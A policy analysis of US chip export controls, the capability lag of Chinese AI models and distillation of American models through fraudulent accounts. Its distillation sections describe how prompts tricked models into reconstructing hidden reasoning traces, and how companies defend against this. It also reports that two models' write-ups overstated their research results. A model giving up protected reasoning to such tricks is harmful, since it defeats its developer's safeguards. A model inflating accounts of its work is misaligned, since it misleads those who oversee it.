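Some Chinese-designed chips come from foreign factories. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei ordered them through another company, Sophgo. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites this as an example of the weakness that BIS's January 2025 foundry rule was meant to fix.

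Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The simplest way to do so is for the designer to get BIS approval. BIS (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply to December 31, 2026, and treats applicants as authorised for 180 days, so some could continue without a final decision until mid-2027.

The rule's status became uncertain in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China warned that foundries might think they could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without checking them. Several Chinese AI chip designers still relied on Samsung and TSMC when BIS issued its November 2026 rule, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026).

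Under the November rule, the ways to overcome the presumption depend on where an unapproved designer or its parent company is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster explains, so a Chinese company can no longer use a subsidiary in Singapore to hide its ownership. Caixin expects the rule to hurt Chinese model developers but help Chinese foundries and toolmakers, which will gain customers. In the short run, those customers will compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity.

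### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

Caixin's point about customers is central to the best-known argument against the controls. China can subsidise a chipmaker, but it is harder to make companies buy an inferior chip when they can get Nvidia's. American controls remove the Nvidia option. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) makes this case for investors, and Jensen Huang has made it for years. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst quoted by Tao, thinks a long halt in H200 shipments could speed the move to domestic chips.

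Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls, and that its leaders wanted self-reliance in chips long before 2022. The Institute for Progress says Huawei can already sell everything it makes. If so, Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei.

China's spending gives each side some support. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with about 204 billion, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion ($47.5 billion), about as much as the first two combined. The programme was eight years old when the broad controls began, but it grew much larger afterwards. The 2019 fund is ambiguous evidence because Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List earlier that year.

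Older types of chip, which US export controls mostly don't cover, show a similar pattern. China's share of world production rose from about 17% in 2015 to 32% in 2023, or about two percentage points a year, and then to 40% in 2025, or four points a year. Its share was already growing without a ban, and the growth sped up once China had reason to fear one.

The clearest sign of a protected market is in chipmaking equipment. In the seven quarters after mid-2024, sales by China's five largest toolmakers grew 36% a year, while the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell 3% a year. Selling China more Nvidia chips would do little to reverse this, because Chinese factories buy local tools for fear of losing access to foreign ones.

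Beijing's decisions are the strongest evidence against Huang. In 2025 it told companies not to buy the H20 or the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The Council on Foreign Relations thought refusing the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing held back most of those too. It may still be bargaining, now for Blackwells. Feith suggests two other motives: some officials may want to make Chinese laboratories use Huawei's chips, and others may see no need for H200s while companies can smuggle or rent better chips. Whatever the reason, Beijing can protect Huawei's market without US export controls, so loosening them would not necessarily open it.

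The protected-market argument is more persuasive about the 2030s than about 2028. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so more customers would not lead to more chips until SMIC and CXMT expanded. They would help fund that expansion and improve Huawei's software, CANN. Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascend chips find faults in CANN and help fix them, much as American laboratories did for Nvidia. Through 2028, tight controls probably deprive China of far more computing power than they add by encouraging its chipmakers, but this becomes less certain the longer the controls last.

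### Electricity as a partial offset

China has a large advantage in using weak chips because it has plenty of electricity to run them. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 it will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure. Much of that power would come from coal plants that now run less than half the time.

Chinese chips use that power less efficiently. A Huawei system built from 910Cs needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's Blackwell racks for the same computing power, so 280 gigawatts would support as much computing as about 110 gigawatts used for Blackwells. That would still roughly match what the United States could power with Blackwells. China's efficiency disadvantage is likely to grow, though, because Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

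But China will not have nearly enough chips to use all this power by 2028. At the 910C system's efficiency, one million H100-equivalents would draw about 2 gigawatts, less than 1% of the total. Even if production ramps up strongly and reaches 6 million, they would draw only about 13 gigawatts. Cheap power lets Chinese companies keep inefficient chips running and means Huawei doesn't have to design for low power consumption, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips from SMIC and CXMT.

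Electricity could narrow the gap more by limiting the US than by helping China. American developers have the chips but face long waits for grid connections, turbines and permits, and Goujon and colleagues expect these delays to limit new power supply through 2030. Chips waiting for power count towards Nvidia's output but add nothing to the computing power that American laboratories can use.

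## How a compute gap becomes a gap in model capability

Chips affect the balance in 2028 mainly through the models that developers train and run on them. A count of chips does not show how many months ahead the best model will be. In early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model that anyone could download, was three months behind the American frontier by one measure. Earlier that year, US government testers had put the best DeepSeek model eight months behind.

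### How far behind Chinese models were in 2026

Analysts usually measure the lag by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and working out how much earlier an American model first scored as high. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared only hacking skills, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached.

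Nathan Lambert (in the newsletter Interconnects) and Mowshowitz (in *On Kimi K3*) also gave estimates in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
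| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, in Import AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the frontier, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and the frontier, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |

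Others went further in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month lead might have collapsed. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November and said it rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba did not publish the weights, so comparisons of open-weight models leave it out and overstate the Chinese lag if Alibaba's claim is right. Comparisons of publicly released models understate the American lead when American companies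 withhold models from the public, as Anthropic did in April when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private tests. Developers can train their models on a public test's questions, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked into the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

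Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores show how much the choice of tests can matter. On October 24, it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded several of the tests, so that 60% of the index now uses private questions or answers. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and K3.1 Pro scored 46. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12, although no model had changed. The new tests also cover different work, such as scientific research and code that a project's maintainers would accept, so private questions may not be the only reason the gap grew.

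A single index can also show a trend that most of its components do not. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend of the Artificial Analysis index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on December 3. The paper then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement in the overall index had come from coding. On December 3, Raschka published the 93-day figure.

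The gap looks smaller still in percentage terms. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was about 3%, according to the state newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Stanford University's AI Index reported in April that the gap had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% (Business Today, 2026).

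The Stanford finding rests on Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026). On Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so a percentage lead means little. If top models score about 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. Voters may also be unable to tell which answer is better on very hard questions, where a stronger model should stand out.

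The lag also depends on the task. On a joint British and American test of hacking skills, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Future hacking scores will be harder to interpret, because Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits.

Even a good index is imprecise. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, a score of about 145, with a confidence range of 141 to 147. By Epoch AI's calculation, the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so that range alone covers about five months of progress.

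Most of this evidence fits a lag of three to eight months. The upper half of that range is more likely for general ability, because private tests, which are harder to prepare for, show larger gaps.

### A formula for the lag

A simple calculation connects the compute gap to the capability lead. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, that the follower always has 1/*R* as much, and that a model's capability depends only on effective compute. The follower matches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown *R* times:

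*g<sup>lag</sup> = R, so lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g*

If hardware grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, *g* is 13.5. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, puts compute growth at fivefold a year, which would raise *g* to 15. The figure for algorithms is less certain. Hardware growth could also slow as developers run short of money or electricity. If it slowed to threefold a year, *g* would be 9.

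| Compute gap (*R*) | Lag if *g* = 9 | Lag if *g* = 13.5 | Lag if *g* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 6x | 10 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 12x | 14 months | 11.5 months | 11 months |
| 17x | 15.5 months | 13 months | 12.5 months |
| Gap needed for a 24-month lag | 81x | 182x | 225x |

Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the compute gap adds the same amount of time to the lag, about three months if *g* is 13.5. Export controls therefore affect the capability lead much less than they affect compute. The earlier interpolation from Rhodium Group's figures gave an installed-base gap of 5x or 6x in 2028 under transactional controls and 9x to 13x under tight ones. By the formula, the lag would be seven or eight months under transactional controls and 10 to 12 months under tight ones, so tight controls would add about two to four months.

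Anthropic expects tight export controls to produce a much longer lead, of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that the United States would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but doesn't specify whether that counts new chips or the installed base. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year (*g* = 13.5), an 11x gap gives a lag of 11 months, just below the bottom of Anthropic's range. For the same gap to give a lag of 24 months, effective compute would have to grow only 3.3-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation of faster progress. Something other than the size of the compute gap would have to explain the upper half of the range.

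The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 154 in November 2025 to 174, according to Globaia, a gain of 20 points in about a year compared with the usual 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind in early 2026. That lag equalled 8 points, as much as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that each month now represented more progress.

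The capability gap can also be measured by the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. scaling01 uses this length as a stand-in for difficulty in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Globaia estimates that it doubles every four months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead can complete tasks four times as long, and one 24 months ahead, 64 times as long.

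### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both countries' compute grows at the same rate, which tight controls are meant to prevent. If China added no chips at all, its effective compute would grow only through better algorithms. At threefold a year, it would need 20 months to close a sixfold gap, which is well within Anthropic's range. But in Rhodium Group's tight scenario, China keeps adding chips. Even if its domestic production ramps up slowly, the gap in the installed base widens only from 12x in 2027 to 17x in 2030, so Chinese compute grows nearly as fast as American compute after the initial cut-off.

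The formula also treats each country as a single laboratory, which leaves out how compute is divided within each country. Harithas pointed out that Beijing could pool its chips. If the United States had 12 times as much compute as China, but the leading Chinese laboratory had 40% of its country's compute and the leading American one had 20%, the gap between the two laboratories would be only 6x.

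Training estimates from Epoch AI suggest that in 2025 the gap in training compute between some leading American and Chinese models was much larger than the gap in the two countries' installed compute, which ChinaTalk puts at 3x to 8x. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much. The estimates for the American models are speculative, but the differences are large enough that they would remain even if the errors were sizeable.

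Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, only about seven months after American models passed that score in April. Grok 4 had scored 147 and GPT-5 150. The formula gives a lag of nearly 13 months for a 16x gap, so Moonshot was getting roughly three times as much capability from each unit of training compute as the formula assumes. A national gap of 5x does give the observed seven months, but the match may be a coincidence. The gap in training compute may have been larger, and the follower may have offset it by using compute more efficiently.

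Part of that ability comes from the spread of algorithms. Researchers publish, change jobs and study one another's open-weight models, so a follower does not have to rediscover everything. If new American methods took six months to reach China, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, that delay would add only about two and a half months to the lag. Distillation may also help the follower keep up.

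If US policy could remove the whole threefold advantage and double the 16x gap in training compute, the lag would be about 16 months, which is within Anthropic's range. But some of the threefold advantage comes from Chinese developers' own work, which the United States cannot take away.

Besides training new models, developers also use compute to run many smaller experiments and to serve customers. Suppose the United States has 120 units of compute and China has 10. If American developers use 40 units to serve customers and Chinese developers use 5, they have 80 and 5 left for research and training, a gap of 16x and a lag of 13 months. If the Americans use 80 and the Chinese only 2, the gap is 5x and the lag is seven months. A government that cared most about frontier models could therefore shorten its country's lag by leaving domestic users short of AI.

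Chinese executives complain that compute is scarce. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". There are also early signs of delay. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to a report from late November that US limits on compute could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. If those delays happen, the measured lag will grow by a day for every day that American models improve and Chinese developers release nothing better.

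### Whether scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many observers argued that export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek had trained R1 and its predecessor, V3, on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules.

The best evidence for a wider effect comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, relative to American research. These included compressing models, running them with less compute, adapting them by changing only a few parameters, and fitting them onto small devices.

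The timing fits the scarcity argument, but it does not prove that the controls caused the shift. Price competition among many companies might have led to the same shift anyway. The methods mostly reduce the computing power needed to run or adapt a finished model, so a limited supply of chips can serve more users. They help less with training a new frontier model.

Kimi K3 is better evidence on training. According to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Moonshot attributes its progress to new designs rather than distillation. These include a new optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and less compute-intensive forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, less than 4%, for each piece of text it processes. This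 design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store a great deal of knowledge without using all its parameters at every step.

Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but cannot replace it, which is right as arithmetic. If Chinese developers doubled their efficiency and American developers did not, the lag would shrink by about three months. To offset a 12x compute gap, Chinese developers would have to become and remain 12 times as efficient as their American competitors.

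Chinese laboratories would find it hard to keep their efficiency gains to themselves while publishing so much. Moonshot and DeepSeek release their models' weights, and American laboratories, which keep more of their own methods secret, can study the designs and use them on far more chips. Efficiency gains prompted by chip scarcity are therefore likely to help both sides, though they may help China first.

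Moonshot's latest improvement also came largely from more compute. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, where Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. Mowshowitz had judged that K3 was closer to the frontier in later training than in the initial training on huge amounts of text. Initial training needs the largest linked clusters, so a chip shortage should be more visible in Moonshot's next base model than it was in K3.1 Pro.

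ChinaTechNews reports Bloomberg Intelligence's view that Chinese firms may be trading some performance for efficiency, and that it is too early to know which approach will do better. For 2028, the evidence supports a modest version of the scarcity argument. Scarcity has probably encouraged useful methods and shortened the lag by a few months, but chip supply still matters to Chinese developers.

### Recursive self-improvement

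The formula gives a steady lag if the ratio between the two countries stays the same. Recursive self-improvement could change that, because a better model would help its owner build the next one sooner. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to become a lead in algorithms this way, and then a durable lead in AI.

Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, laboratories have used AI for years to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. At the other, models would build their successors without human help, which is not yet possible but may be getting close. It is unclear whether the first to get there would gain a decisive lead or the effects would come gradually.

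How AI's acceleration of research affects the American lead depends on how quickly the benefits spread to China. Suppose the lead is eight months at the end of 2026, and AI then doubles the pace of American progress but doesn't change China's. Each year, American developers make as much progress as Chinese developers would in two, so the lead grows by 12 months a year, to 20 months at the end of 2027 and 32 at the end of 2028. If Chinese developers get equally useful tools, both countries double their pace and the lead falls to four months, because China covers the same distance in half the time.

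In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate properly.

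Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

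In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested two models on a harder part of AI research, inventing a training method. The goal was to match a recent human method that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

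These findings can all be true. AI may be very good at research tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check, which would speed up a company's progress on similar tasks, but still be poor at finding new ideas. The three studies also cover different companies and models.

The argument for gradual effects is that AI does not yet speed up every research task. If writing code takes 30% of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before. Someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. As AI takes over more of this work, the remaining tasks limit how fast the project can go.

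One likely remaining limit is compute for experiments. Thousands of AI systems doing research cannot test their ideas faster if they all share the same chips. This limit would make a sudden takeoff less likely, but it would also favour the country with more chips. Anthropic could therefore be wrong about the speed of recursive self-improvement and still be right that having more compute is an advantage in it. A shortage of chips would also limit how many AI researchers a Chinese laboratory could run.

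So far, the lag does not clearly show that an American lead is compounding. American models improved unusually fast in 2026, yet the best open-weight Chinese model was only 93 days behind in December on Raschka's measure, as one would expect if Chinese developers had sped up too. This evidence is early, because the acceleration METR reported is recent and may first appear in unreleased models.

Chinese laboratories can already use AI in their own research, because they have open-weight models close to the frontier and some have also used American models. In Anthropic's second scenario, China nearly catches up partly because it still has access to American models for research. If the best research tools stay within American companies, an American lead of 20 months or more by 2028 is plausible even with a compute gap of about 12x. If Chinese developers can use tools nearly as good, the same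 compute gap is more likely to mean a lead of a year or less.

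## Chinese access to American models

Chinese laboratories can train their own models on an American model's answers, a technique called distillation, or use the American model to write code and analyse experiments. Both methods give them some of the benefit of American chips without importing any. Almost all the public evidence concerns distillation.

### How distillation works

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so Chinese laboratories buy access from resellers who run networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests to make the distillation harder to detect.

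The laboratory then sends the American model huge numbers of similar prompts about a narrow skill, such as coding, and saves the answers. It trains its own model to predict those answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The laboratory can also use the American model to write practice tasks or grade the work of the model it is training.

The most valuable part of an answer is the reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it replies. American companies generally show customers only a summary, so distillers try to trick the model into revealing the full trace. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

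Distillation helps most when a model is starting to learn a new skill. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, mentions a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese laboratory could collect worked answers from one of these models and use them for a first round of fine-tuning, though much work would remain. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open research projects have struggled to learn from the top models and have sometimes done better with a smaller one.

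The student model also needs compute for reinforcement learning, which follows fine-tuning. Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of this compute goes to generating the attempts the model learns from, and that the model must generate them itself. Distillation still partly makes up for a shortage of chips, because the American company's chips produce the training data. Lambert thinks getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs. A chip shortage therefore makes distillation more attractive to Chinese laboratories but limits what they can do with the results.

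### What American companies have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert guessed that an exchange was between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens long, which allows a rough estimate of each campaign's size.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Implied tokens | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
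| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, was fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens. MiniMax and Moonshot therefore collected enough data to improve their models noticeably, while DeepSeek's campaign was little more than an experiment. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax shifted nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so its staff evidently valued the newest model's answers.

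Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. But OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Google has also argued that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities.

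OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a further operation, which began in early July and manipulated the company's models into reproducing hidden reasoning. In October, Anthropic added Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, to the list of accused companies, saying it had distilled American models' hacking skills (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic also said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. That is several times Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns, though Anthropic's figure may count prompts as well as answers.

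### How much distillation explains

Two experiments by American companies measure part of the gain. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. 许 reports that the first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second scored 71.8%. The first therefore failed about 30% fewer tasks. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security tasks, and the students trained on exact traces again did better, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

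These results show that hiding reasoning traces is worthwhile, but they don't show how much of Chinese models' capability comes from distillation. To measure that, the companies would have needed to train another student model on no American data, or on answers from a Chinese open-weight model.

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. In February, Lambert accepted that it could help a laboratory catch up in particular skills but doubted that its effect could easily be measured in months. By the summer, Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Claude Fable 5 also probably came out too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs.

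Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that using answers from frontier models is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but does not think Chinese laboratories would slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would set Chinese laboratories back temporarily. It expects the independent laboratories to suffer most, while large technology companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

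Anthropic replies that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on what laboratories extract from American models. Its own disclosure supports this weakly for DeepSeek and more strongly for MiniMax. In *Updates, August 2026*, the machine-learning researcher Raffel (2026) writes that very little is known about how distillation attacks work or how effective they are, partly because the attackers are unlikely to share details. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody has measured by how much.

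### What companies can do

Companies already ban customers by region and check identities. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters used most. It also shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that OpenAI bans thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts in a week.

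Since the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning. Distillers used to edit the record of a conversation and repeatedly ask the model to explain its earlier thoughts. Anthropic no longer lets new accounts edit that record for its latest models, and OpenAI's system discards the hidden reasoning if a user changes an earlier message. Both companies also scan for attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

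Those are large improvements, but attackers will look for new methods, and Anthropic warns that they can move to a less protected company's model. A student also still learns something from summaries, as the score of 71.8% shows. Another approach is to alter the traces so that a student learns less from them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this in a way that distillers will not easily notice.

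Hiding a model's reasoning also harms honest customers. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often shows the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

### What the government can do

By May 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published a memorandum on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against the practice, according to Anthropic. In November, OpenAI was still asking Congress to legislate.

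Export-control law is poorly suited to restricting Chinese access to American models. BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it has not received an export, and it treats rented chips the same way, as Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List would therefore make it harder for the laboratory to buy chips but would not clearly cover its queries to Claude. Treasury sanctions would reach further, since they can forbid Americans to provide services as well as goods. But American companies already refuse to sell knowingly to these laboratories, so sanctions would mainly punish a laboratory by cutting it off from foreign customers, banks and suppliers.

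The November 2026 rule removed the only export control written for models themselves, the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for the weights of closed models. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

Removing the control on model weights does not affect distillation, because distillers collect a model's answers and never see its weights. It matters more for training in the United States. The 2025 rule came with a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for a foreign firm's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights. A Chinese company that trains a large model in an American data centre no longer faces that control when it takes the weights to China.

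### Open weights and published research

Even the 2025 rule exempted open-weight models, because a government cannot usefully license something that anyone can download. Developers can also use the answers of open-weight models to train other models. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Chinese laboratories can use Kimi in the same way. If one of them distils an American model and publishes the resulting weights, the others can get some of the benefit without opening fraudulent accounts of their own.

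Published research spreads even more easily. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed many of the most important ideas, including scaling laws and reasoning models, and that others then copied them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a rival that has several independent routes to a capability, such as distillation, theft, its own research or another developer's release, and uses whichever succeeds first. If there are three routes and each would take 18 months on average by itself, together they take six months on average. Closing one raises the average to nine months. Commey assumes that success is equally likely at any moment, which is not realistic for research, but blocking distillation still delays Chinese laboratories less when they have good substitutes.

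### Banning customers and banning distillation

Unlike a ban on distillation, a ban on Chinese customers would apply regardless of how they used the models. Anthropic already has such a ban. If Congress imposed it on every American company, Chinese hospitals, exporters and software firms would lose lawful access too, and most would turn to Chinese models. Their fees would then help Moonshot or Alibaba pay for chips. The ban would affect determined distillers less, since they already use false identities.

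Under a transactional regime, American companies might instead sell to identified Chinese customers and forbid them to train models on the answers. The seller could then monitor each customer's traffic rather than search for it among thousands of false accounts. The seller would still have to infer from usage patterns whether a customer was training a model, and a customer could stay under the limits or pass answers to someone else.

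A distillation ban could also harm Americans. Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026) argues that the phrase "distillation attack" confuses a standard training method with jailbreaking and false identities, and that Congress might restrict American companies that build on Chinese models. A narrower law would ban fraudulent access but keep the training method legal.

### The effect on the lead by 2028

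Kimi K2 Thinking lagged American models by about seven months, although its training compute implied a lag of nearly 13. If the compute estimates are right, distillation, published research and Moonshot's own ideas together saved it about six months, which suggests an upper limit on what a complete stop to distillation could achieve. Distillation's share of those six months is a guess. A share between a sixth and a half would fit the sceptics' view that distillation is useful but not decisive, and would mean that tight limits on access to American models add one to three months to the American lead. Adding the 10 to 12 months that the formula gives for tight chip controls would bring the lead to 11 to 15 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range.

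With loose access, Chinese laboratories would keep those one to three months. They would probably not catch up, since Dario Amodei's point that distillers follow the frontier is usually right, though not always. Lambert recalls that a version of Claude Sonnet once surpassed the larger Claude Opus, and attributes this largely to how well Anthropic had distilled Opus.

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, using American models as research assistants could matter far more by 2028 than distilling them. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic said Fable 5 would quietly become less effective for people using it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Such limits could add many months to the American lead or almost none, depending on how much better the newest American models are at research than open-weight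 ones.

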